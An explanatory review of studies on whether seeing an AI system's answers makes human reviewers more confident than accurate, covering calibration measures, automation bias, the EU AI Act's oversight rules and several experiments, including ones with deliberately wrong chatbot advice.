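# Does AI Advice Make Human Reviewers Overconfident?

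## What overconfidence, AI advice and oversight mean here

Many organisations have a person check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. This reviewer can approve the output, correct it, reject it or escalate the case to someone else, and that choice is the oversight decision. The check depends on the reviewer noticing the system's errors and having a fair sense of how likely their own decision is to be right, since someone who already feels sure has little reason to look again or ask a colleague.

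Suppose an insurance assessor reviews a water damage claim that an AI system has recommended paying. The assessor reads the file, sees nothing wrong and approves the claim, feeling 90% sure that this is correct. Nobody can tell from one claim whether 90% is too high. But if the assessor approves a hundred claims with the same confidence and about ninety of the approvals turn out to be correct, that confidence was accurate. If only seventy-five do, the assessor was overconfident. The question is whether seeing the AI's recommendation first makes such overconfidence more likely.

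AI advice here means an answer, rating or recommendation from an AI system that a person sees before making a final decision. There is some reason to suspect that it makes reviewers overconfident. In several experiments, people who saw AI advice gained more in confidence than in accuracy. In separate studies, people checking machine output missed errors they could have caught. But the experiments compare confidence with accuracy, while the studies of checking measure missed errors, and a reviewer can do badly on one measure and well on the other.

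### Confidence against accuracy

The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, take the formula from earlier work in psychology:

overconfidence gap = average stated probability of being right − share of answers that are right

Suppose an assessor, Ana, decides ten claims, states 80% confidence in each decision, and gets six right. Her gap is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. A negative gap would mean underconfidence. Michael and colleagues calculated the same gap for eleven language models, which stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of the questions right, a gap of 9 points.

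Calibration is a stricter standard than a gap of zero. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers to which they give 80% confidence, on 60% of those to which they give 60%, and so on. Someone who is 100% sure of half their answers and 60% sure of the rest, and who gets 80% right in both halves, has a gap of zero because their average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, yet every confidence figure is 20 points off. To detect such cases, researchers often compute the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Because the differences are absolute, the result does not show whether confidence was too high or too low, as Michael and colleagues point out, so a study that reports only this number cannot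 show that anyone was overconfident.

Reviewers most need to be able to tell which decisions are doubtful. This ability is called discrimination, and neither measure captures it. Ana has a colleague, Ben, who also gets six claims out of ten right.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six right decisions | 80% | 90% |
| Confidence on the four wrong decisions | 80% | 65% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% |
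| Overconfidence gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Expected calibration error | 20 points | 32 points |
| Difference in confidence, right minus wrong | 0 points | 25 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.175 |

Ben has the same gap as Ana and a worse calibration error, because none of the claims he rated at 65% were right. He is still far more useful, because if the office tells its assessors to escalate anything below 75%, he will escalate exactly the four decisions he would have got wrong, while no threshold helps with Ana. Escalating a case, or saying "I don't know", is a form of abstention, and it works only as well as the person's discrimination allows.

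Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain why the two properties need separate measures. Answers can be sorted into four counts by whether they were right and whether confidence was high, but a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy across those counts also depends on how confident a person is overall. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids that problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Ana scores 0.5, no better than chance, and Ben scores a perfect 1. However, the same person tends to score higher on an easy task than on a hard one, so advice that changes how often people are right can change their measured discrimination even if their insight into their own errors stays the same.

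Even when a model's confidence is well calibrated, if it discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers, avoiding errors means losing many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a language model with well-calibrated confidence and a 25% error rate. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model has to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

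The Brier score mixes all of this into one number. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau on how to grade weather forecasts. In the form now common for yes-or-no outcomes, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

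Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

For Ana this is (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% every time. The score is a good overall measure, but an improvement in it doesn't show what changed. People may have got more answers right, lowered their average confidence, or become better at spotting their own mistakes.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

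Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean different things. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes three, using the example of a ten-question quiz. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five answers right but got only three. Overplacement is overrating your performance relative to others, as when she thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate. In a typical test, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile, but such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

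Overestimation is the kind of overconfidence that matters most for oversight. An assessor may well believe that colleagues are worse at the job, but that belief doesn't change what a wrongly paid claim costs. However, about three-quarters of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy reviewed asked for confidence one question at a time. When each question has two possible answers, this method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. If you are too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone, you have overrated both your performance and the precision of your knowledge. Most experiments on AI advice that use two-option questions share this limit. It matters little here, because the assessor's 90% is too high whichever term is used.

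Moore and Healy also found that people overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, which affects how to read any overconfidence gap. They explain this pattern without assuming that people are vain. A quiz taker starts with some expectation, say five out of ten, and finishes with a rough impression of how it went. The sensible estimate lies between the two, so it will tend to be too high, near four, if the true score was three, and too low if the true score was nine.

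So a larger gap on one set of questions than on another may reflect only a difference in difficulty. Good AI advice raises accuracy, which in effect makes the task easier, so the hard-easy pattern alone should shrink the gap. If the gap grows instead, something else is probably raising confidence.

### The standard advice experiment

Most of the evidence on AI advice comes from one design, the judge-advisor system, in which a participant answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used it with photographs of crowds. Participants guessed how many people were in a picture and rated their confidence that the guess was within 10% of the truth. They then saw a number labeled as either the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. Finally, they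 gave a new estimate and confidence rating.

Because the design records an answer before and after, it shows how far the advice moved each person. The usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|

If a participant first guesses 200 people, sees the advice "300" and settles on 275, the weight is 75 / 100 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first guess, 0.5 means they moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. When the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and Bogert and colleagues dropped those cases. The formula uses absolute values, so it also gives 0.5 to someone who moves away from the advice, from 200 to 150.

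Weight on advice measures reliance, or how closely a person's final decision follows the AI's. It does not measure whether the reliance was wise. In the first two of the three experiments by Bogert and colleagues, the advice was always the true count, so a participant with a weight of 1 would have been exactly right every time, and any lower weight was a mistake.

People can't move partway toward the AI's answer on a yes-or-no question, so researchers count how often they switch to it after first disagreeing. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile, read an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again, rating their confidence both times.

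Two features of this design limit what it can show about reviewers. The first is the confidence scale, which had four steps from "not at all" to "extremely" confident in Bogert and colleagues' study and seven in *More Isn't Always Better*. Ratings like these can show that confidence rose after advice, but not that it exceeded accuracy, because measuring that gap requires confidence expressed as a percentage. The second is that participants commit to their own answer before the advice appears, whereas the insurance assessor sees the recommendation from the start and may never form an independent view. Only evidence about people who actually check machine output can settle whether the results carry over to them.

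### Relying too much and being too sure

A reviewer can rely heavily on AI advice without being overconfident, or be overconfident while relying on it very little. For example, four reviewers might use the same AI, which is right on 90% of cases, in different ways.

| | Not overconfident | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| **Always follows the AI** | Right 90% of the time, 90% sure. Gap: 0 | Right 90% of the time, 99% sure. Gap: 9 points |
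| **Ignores the AI** | Right 70% of the time, 70% sure. Gap: 0 | Right 70% of the time, 90% sure. Gap: 20 points |

The reviewers in the top left and bottom right of the table both report 90% confidence. The first relies fully on the AI, and that confidence matches the reviewer's accuracy. The second never relies on the AI and has the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in the table.

The top-left reviewer has good average confidence but is still no use as a safeguard. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer detects, and someone who follows the AI every time has a catch rate of zero. This reviewer is also 90% confident on every case, so they show no discrimination and cannot identify the cases that deserve a second look.

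Automation bias is the tendency to accept machine output with too little attention to evidence against it. It leads people to miss errors in two ways. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong output. For example, the assessor pays a claim because the AI recommends it, even though the invoice in the file is dated before the flood. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the AI was supposed to mark suspicious invoices but marked none, so the assessor never opened them.

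People can show automation bias even when they underestimate a machine's accuracy. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes students who performed a simulated flight task with an automated monitor. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that their gauges could not. On average, they thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet on the six occasions when its instructions were wrong and the other instruments contradicted them, the students followed them 3.92 times on average. By contrast, people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions. A person's opinion of the machine, their reliance on it and their confidence in the final decision are separate quantities, so measuring one does not measure the others.

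### Why the law has an interest

The European Union's AI Act relies on human reviewers as a safeguard. Its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively. This category covers AI in certain regulated products and in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under paragraph 4(b) of the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on a system's output automatically or too heavily, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Other parts of paragraph 4 cover understanding the system's capacities and limitations, interpreting its output correctly, and being able to override or stop it. The article does not cover how sure overseers are of their own decisions.

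These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the legislative history hardly explains why. They also see a mismatch between who has the duty to address the bias and who controls the conditions that affect it. Article 14 requires the provider, who builds the system, to make awareness of the bias possible, but the organisation that uses it controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect the bias. A provider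 might think that displaying a notice fulfils the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty should be read as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, but they warn that pushing too hard against it could lead reviewers to reject sound output.

Enforcement is also difficult because, for many oversight decisions, nobody can establish what the correct, unbiased outcome would have been. Overconfidence at work is hard to measure for the same reason. An insurer can ask its assessors how sure they are, but it can't calculate a catch rate or an overconfidence gap without knowing which claims deserved payment. Experiments avoid this problem by using questions with known answers.

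## How seeing an AI's answer changes confidence and accuracy

People who see an AI's answer often become both more accurate and more confident, and overconfidence grows when their confidence rises more than their accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, measured both on the same answers in an experiment with a control group. Participants saw a language model's real answers, right or wrong, whereas some experiments give people deliberately bad advice. Compared with the control group, their accuracy rose by about 6 or 7 percentage points and their confidence by 10 to 15.

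### Reasoning questions with and without a model's answer

Sun and colleagues wanted questions that the models could not have memorised. They took facts from Wikidata, a database of linked facts about people, places and things, and used software to derive new facts from them by rules of logic. For example, if the database lists the writer Richard Brautigan as an influence on Haruki Murakami, it follows that Brautigan influenced Murakami. Harder questions combined several such steps. Each question took the form "Is it true that ...?" and had a known answer. For the human participants, the researchers chose 2,000 questions and checked by hand that the wording was clear, so that mistakes would come from missing knowledge or bad reasoning.

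They first tested 545 people without any AI. Each person answered ten questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. A cash prize gave participants a reason to state these probabilities honestly. For one of the questions, a computer drew a random number between 0 and 100%. When the number was below the participant's stated confidence, she won the prize if her answer was right. When it was higher, she entered a lottery for the prize, with that number as her chance of winning. Someone who thinks her answer has a 70% chance of being right does best by saying 70%. If she says 90%, she may have to rely on her answer when the lottery offered an 80% chance, and if she says 50%, she may enter a lottery with worse odds than her answer.

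These participants were 70% confident on average but got 66% of the questions right. Their overconfidence was in the answers they felt sure of. When they reported 100% confidence, they were right 81% of the time, but when they reported 50%, they were right 54% of the time.

The advice experiment used the same pool of questions and the same prize rule with new participants, and the analysis included 1,161 of them. Everyone answered the questions, stated their confidence and then could revise both. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. The control group saw only their own first response before revising. The "answer" group also saw a model's answer. The "answer plus confidence" group saw the model's answer and its stated probability of being right. The experiment needed a control group because people might change their minds, or grow more sure, just from thinking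 about a question again.

The advice for each question came from one of three models, chosen at random. On the 2,000 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 68% right, OpenAI's o1 got 81%, and the small 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 got 62%. All three are much weaker than today's best models.

| | Control | Answer | Answer plus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 64.8% → 65.2% | 63.0% → 69.0% | 62.4% → 69.9% |
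| Confidence, before → after | 68.1% → 69.2% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 68.5% → 84.5% |
| Overconfidence gap, before → after | 3.3 → 4.0 points | 3.7 → 8.7 points | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

The effect of the advice is the change in each advice group minus the change in the control group. In the answer group, accuracy rose by 6.0 points, against 0.4 in the control group, so the advice added 5.6 points. Confidence rose by 11.0 points, against 1.1, so the advice added 9.9. The advice therefore increased the gap between confidence and accuracy by 4.3 points, based on the rounded figures in the table, or 4.2 in Sun and colleagues' own analysis. Confidence rose by almost 1.8 points for each point of accuracy the advice added.

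By the same calculation, the answer plus confidence group gained 7.1 points of accuracy and 14.9 points of confidence. Sun and colleagues put the increase in the gap at 7.6 points. The extra gain in accuracy over the answer group could be due to chance, but the extra increase in the gap was statistically significant. Sun and colleagues say the gap nearly tripled, which is true relative to the 4-point gap among people tested without AI. But this group's own gap started at 6.1 points and grew to about 2.4 times that size.

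The three models were right 70% of the time on average, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored about 70%. The advice groups scored 69% and 70%. Confidence of about 70% would have matched their accuracy on average, but the groups reported 78% and 85%.

The growth of the gap is also the reverse of what the hard-easy pattern predicts when people get more answers right.

Two details make the study's exact figures less certain. Sun and colleagues excluded 203 of the 1,364 people who finished the experiment, based on how often each person reported confidence above 50%. Among all 1,364, starting accuracy was about 63% and starting confidence about 64%, so the modest overconfidence before the advice depends largely on who stayed in the sample. The answer plus confidence group also gave their first answers faster than the other groups, though not in the first round. They may have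 put in less effort because they had learned that help was coming. If so, their first answers were less accurate than they could have managed alone, and the measured gain in accuracy is too large.

Still, a bigger gap can cancel out the benefit of better answers. Sun and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in which a person decides how much to invest in an answer based on how likely it seems to be right. Someone who only needs the right answer gains from the advice, but someone who must also decide how much to invest may invest too much and end up worse off, even though the answer is more often correct. A reviewer makes a similar decision when choosing whether to escalate. If the insurance office from the earlier example escalates anything below 75% confidence, it would escalate an answer with the answer group's average confidence before the advice (67%) but not after it (78%).

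### Why unsure people drive the effect

The averages combine large changes among participants who were unsure at the start with small changes among the rest. Sun and colleagues split the first answers at the median level of confidence. Below the median, seeing a model's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and the gap by 7.0 points. When the model's confidence was also displayed, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and the gap by 14.1 points. Above the median, participants barely changed.

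This is partly because unsure people's confidence has more room to rise. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is 50% confident is guessing, and any reason to prefer one answer will raise that figure. Someone who is already 95% sure can gain at most 5 points. This explains why confidence rose, but not why it rose too far. To help explain that, the table divides the cases again by whether the model's stated confidence was above 90%. It shows the effects for the answer group compared with the control group.

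| Participant at the start | Model's stated confidence | Participant right at the start | Model right | Effect on accuracy | Effect on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Above 90% | 54.5% | 76.5% | +15.1 points | +0.6 points |
| Unsure | 90% or below | 54.3% | 50.1% | −3.8 points | +18.8 points |
| Sure | Above 90% | 74.5% | 79.8% | +5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Sure | 90% or below | 67.7% | 51.8% | −4.9 points | +7.1 points |

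Adding the last two columns gives the effect on confidence. Unsure participants became about 15 points more confident whether the model's stated confidence was high or low. When the model's stated confidence was high, it was right about three-quarters of the time, participants' accuracy also rose by 15 points, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy hardly changed. When its stated confidence was low, the model did no better than a coin toss, participants' accuracy fell, and almost all of their increase in confidence was overconfidence.

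Participants in the answer group did not see the model's confidence, so they couldn't have known which answers were doubtful. But the group that did see it made a similar mistake. When both the participant and the model were less sure, the advice raised participants' confidence by about 20 points, even though the model's answer was as likely to be wrong as right. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 22.9 points.

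The unsure participants gained accuracy overall because people and models had trouble with different questions. The correlation between people's confidence and the models' confidence was only 0.08, so a person who was guessing got advice of roughly average quality, which was better than a guess. Sun and colleagues argue that if the same questions had been hard for both, unsure people would have gained less accuracy and become more overconfident. This could happen to reviewers, who may most want help with unusual cases that are also hard for the AI.

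### Help with planning an event

In most office work, the AI produces a longer text than a yes-or-no answer, and the user decides what to keep. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied a task closer to this. Participants listed the steps they would take to organise a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. GPT-4 wrote one plan for each event as advice, and everyone who saw the advice saw the same plan. Before and after writing their own plan for each event, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7.

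In the first of two studies, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice and asked for it on 81% of the events. Those who declined it gained more confidence in themselves than those who accepted, while those who accepted gained more confidence in the AI. Because people who turn down help may differ in many ways from people who ask for it, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people in the second study either to receive advice on two of the four events or to plan all four alone.

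Receiving advice raised people's confidence in the AI, but their confidence in themselves after the task did not differ overall from that of people who received no advice (p = .999). Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that advice also raised self-confidence is therefore broader than their results support. Advice did weaken the link between people's self-confidence before and after the task, though this effect only just reached statistical significance (p = .042). Someone who began one standard deviation below the average ended about 0.79 below it without advice and 0.68 below it with advice. Less confident people therefore ended slightly more confident in their plans with advice than without it, while more confident people ended slightly less confident. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that unsure people move the most, but it isn't evidence that everyone becomes more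 confident.

The effect also wore off quickly. Everyone planned the last event without help, and people who had received advice on the previous two events were no more confident in themselves than people who hadn't.

Plans written with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in an ideal plan, compared with 43.5% for plans written without it, but they were more likely to omit steps that the advice left out. Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed three important steps from each piece of advice. People who received the advice included 17.9% of these missing steps in their plans, while people who worked alone included 24.7%. The advice looked complete, which made people less likely to notice that something was missing. A reviewer who checks only what is on the page can make the same error.

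This study cannot show that the overconfidence gap widened, because its confidence ratings are not percentages and a plan that covers 55% of the ideal steps isn't 55% likely to be correct. The researchers could only check whether more confident people wrote better plans, which is closer to discrimination. Random assignment to advice had no clear effect on that relationship. The quality scores also need some caution, because GPT-4 both wrote the advice and graded the plans, and it may have favoured plans that resembled its own.

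### Overestimation with and without ChatGPT

The study most often cited as proof that AI makes people overconfident is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared under the better-known title *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*. In the study, 246 people worked through 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), sending it at least one message per problem as required. Afterwards, they estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

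On average, the people using ChatGPT got 13.0 problems right and thought they had got 16.5. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people from an earlier study who had attempted the same problems without AI and got 9.5 right on average. They fitted a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from random error in people's estimates. On the model's scale of skill, that tendency was 0.45 with ChatGPT and 0.23 without it. AI may have caused the difference, but so may other differences between the groups, which were recruited separately for studies run at different times.

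In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group. They split 500 people into two groups of 250 and offered a bonus for accurate self-estimates, in case participants in the first study hadn't tried to judge themselves well.

| | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Participants' own estimate | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimation | 3.9 | 3.8 |

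The groups with and without AI both overestimated their scores by about 19 or 20 percentage points. AI raised scores by 3.6 problems and people's estimates of their scores by 3.5, so it did not increase the overestimation.

Aalto University, the lead author's university, titled its news release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, illustrates the results with a diagram of a gap that widens with AI. The second study supports neither account, but it is imperfect evidence against them. Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 5 from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their access to ChatGPT.

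The hard-easy pattern is another reason not to dismiss the result. The ChatGPT users solved two-thirds of the problems and the others only half, so by that pattern the ChatGPT users should have overestimated themselves less. Among people without AI, the top quarter of scorers overestimated themselves less than the bottom quarter, though luck exaggerates this difference because some people reach the top quarter by guessing well and don't know it. A person without AI who solved 13 problems might therefore have estimated their score more accurately than a ChatGPT user who solved 13. The second study doesn't directly test this, but it would mean that AI improves people's answers without the improvement in self-assessment that usually comes with doing better.

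One experiment found a growing gap and the other did not, possibly because their participants started with different levels of overconfidence. Sun and colleagues' participants were only about 4 points overconfident before they saw the advice, so the gap had plenty of room to grow. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people without AI already overestimated their scores by about 20 points, and with ChatGPT the average estimate was 17 out of a possible 20, which left little room for more. The studies also measured confidence differently, as Fernandes and colleagues' participants estimated their total score at the end, while Sun and colleagues' participants gave a probability for each answer.

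Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants in their first study to rate their confidence after each problem. The ratings averaged 82.5 out of 100 on right answers and 77.0 on wrong ones. Confidence was not much better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.62, where chance is 0.5). A reviewer relying on confidence this weakly tied to accuracy could not reliably pick out the cases that needed a second look. But the first study had no group of its own working without AI, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the problem.

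Some of the confidence may have come from how people used the chatbot. In the first study, 59% described relying heavily on it, often pasting in the question and accepting its answer. On average, they got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.8. Another 13% described the chatbot as a partner. They got 13.1 right but thought they had got 18.2. Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly also tended to overestimate their scores slightly more. People chose how to use the chatbot and came with their own knowledge of AI, so these differences don't prove that either one caused the overestimation.

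### Studies that seem to show less overconfidence

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models monitor their own thinking, states that AI tools can help to reduce systematic overconfidence in humans. Its source for this claim is the paper by Fernandes and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by 3.5 problems in one study and 3.8 in the other.

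The confusion probably comes from a separate result about the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the worst performers overestimate themselves the most. Fernandes and colleagues' statistical model showed this effect in the earlier sample without AI but not among the ChatGPT users in their first study. With AI, participants' scores were more alike, and strong and weak performers still overestimated themselves, but in a more similar way. An organisation that relied on its best staff to know their own limits could be worse off if those staff became as overconfident as everyone else.

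AI advice does not always raise confidence. In *Algorithm Aversion*, a paper from the Americas Conference on Information Systems, Soleimanof and Neufeld (2025) asked participants to judge another person, gave them AI advice about that person's behaviour and then let them adjust their judgment. They found that the advice could make people less confident. The kind of judgment may matter, since people have often formed their own impression of someone's character and may take the AI's disagreement as a reason to doubt it.

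However, a reviewer can become less confident and remain just as overconfident. Suppose a recruiter is 80% confident in her judgments of applicants, but only 70% of those judgments are correct. If AI advice lowers her confidence to 70% without changing her accuracy, she is no longer overconfident. If poor advice also lowers her accuracy to 60%, she is still overconfident by 10 points and makes worse decisions than before. To show that advice reduces overconfidence, a study needs to find that confidence fell by more than accuracy.

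Soleimanof and Neufeld also found that people's reluctance to take the advice, known as algorithm aversion, had more to do with overconfidence in their own first judgment than with distrust of AI. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that more confident participants hardly responded to AI advice. Koch describes a similar result from He, Kuiper and Gadiraju. In their study of 249 people, those who overestimated their own ability tended to rely on AI too little.

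Using AI doesn't always leave people overconfident about how well they will do. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five conditions, one of them without AI, predicted their scores on a six-item final test. They underestimated themselves in every condition, by 0.93 items without AI and by 0.53 with ordinary AI access. Confidence was slightly higher with AI, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Discrimination didn't differ significantly either, with an average AUROC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. However, predicting a test score is different from judging an answer with the AI's suggestion on the screen.

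### Is advice from people any different?

If a colleague's opinion makes people as overconfident as an AI's does, replacing a human adviser with an AI would not add a new problem. The most useful experiment would give everyone the same advice, tell half that it came from a person and half that it came from a machine, and measure their confidence as a percentage on questions with known answers.

*Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) reports on the one relevant comparison of confidence, a study of perceptual judgments published in *Neuroscience of Consciousness*. Participants were less confident when they believed their partner was a machine than when they believed it was another person, although both "partners" performed identically. This suggests that advice from a person could inflate confidence at least as much as advice from an AI. But how people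 view a machine partner in a perceptual task may have little to do with how they respond to a fluent written answer from a chatbot.

In Bogert and colleagues' experiments on counting crowds, people relied more on estimates labeled as coming from an algorithm than on those labeled as coming from other people. So people might rely more on a machine than on a person and still feel less sure of the result, though no single experiment here tested both reliance and confidence.

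Tools much simpler than generative AI can also raise confidence. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who looked up information online became more confident in their own knowledge, as if they had known the answers themselves. The effect is therefore unlikely to be unique to AI. It is still unclear how its size compares with the effect of a colleague's advice, because Sun and colleagues had no group that received the same answers from a person.

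## What happens when the advice is deliberately wrong

Sun and colleagues' models made their own mistakes, so the questions with wrong advice may have differed from the rest in other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing which questions get wrong advice. But they then also choose how often the advice is wrong, which affects how overconfident people appear.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

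Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. Anyone who checks a suggested answer can find the mistake with simple arithmetic.

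In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, each with a short explanation. The chatbot responded normally on any other subject.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles for which people never opened the chat. When they asked about a puzzle, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

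Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool such as a calculator for part of a task but keep thinking for themselves. However, their experiments recorded people's answers, not their thoughts, so someone counts as having surrendered even if they studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, or had already settled on 10 cents before asking.

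There may be many people of the second sort, since those working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles. If it affected only the 52.8% of cases in which people opened the chat, accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). By this rough estimate, about 27 of every 80 wrong answers that people followed replaced an answer that would have been right. In the other 53 cases, people would probably have been wrong anyway.

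### Why some accounts say 73% and others 80%

News reports give different figures for how often people followed the wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives 80%, while Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, gives 73.2%. Both figures come from Shaw and Nave and cover only the cases in which a person consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

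The 80% figure is rounded from 79.8% in the first experiment. The 73.2% figure pools all three experiments and a small extra online sample, 1,372 people in total. It is lower partly because the pool includes people who were paid for right answers and told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. In 19.7% of the pooled cases, people rejected the wrong advice and solved the puzzle. In the other 7.1%, they rejected it but gave a different wrong answer.

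In the first experiment, when a wrong answer was available, people opened the chat 52.8% of the time. They followed the advice in 79.8% of the cases where they opened it, so they consulted and followed a wrong answer in about 42% of all cases where one was available.

### Confidence with right and wrong advice

After the last puzzle in the first experiment, participants rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 for those working alone and 77.0 for those with the chatbot. Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, the second group's average accuracy was about 51%. If the ratings are read as probabilities, confidence exceeded accuracy by 19.5 points without AI and by about 26 with it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

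In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot. Confidence averaged 82.2 with AI and 77.5 without it. Accuracy was also a few points higher with AI, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 25 points in both cases.

People were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but their accuracy was 74.4% when it was right and 37.7% when it was wrong. Their confidence therefore exceeded their accuracy by about 8 points with right advice and 45 points with wrong advice. Although confidence barely reflected whether the chatbot had misled them, it was still related to accuracy. Shaw and Nave found that each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

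### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second experiment tested whether a 30-second limit would make people depend more on the chatbot. On the one puzzle without AI, the limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chat for at least two puzzles, it reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% with right advice and from 20.4% to 12.1% with wrong advice. Under the limit, people therefore did much better with right advice than without AI, and much worse with wrong advice. But they followed wrong answers no more often with the limit (72.3%) than without it (74.6%).

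In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were not simply more suspicious of the chatbot.

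| Accuracy in the third experiment | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback improved accuracy in every condition, including on the puzzle without AI, so the damage from wrong advice didn't shrink. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points without pay and feedback, and by about 19 with them. The exact size of that difference is uncertain because each person had only one puzzle without AI. Shaw and Nave gave pay and feedback together, so it is unclear which one helped.

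### Film questions and the option not to answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) mainly studied whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports their five experiments with 3,132 participants. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants typed their answers and could abstain by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box empty.

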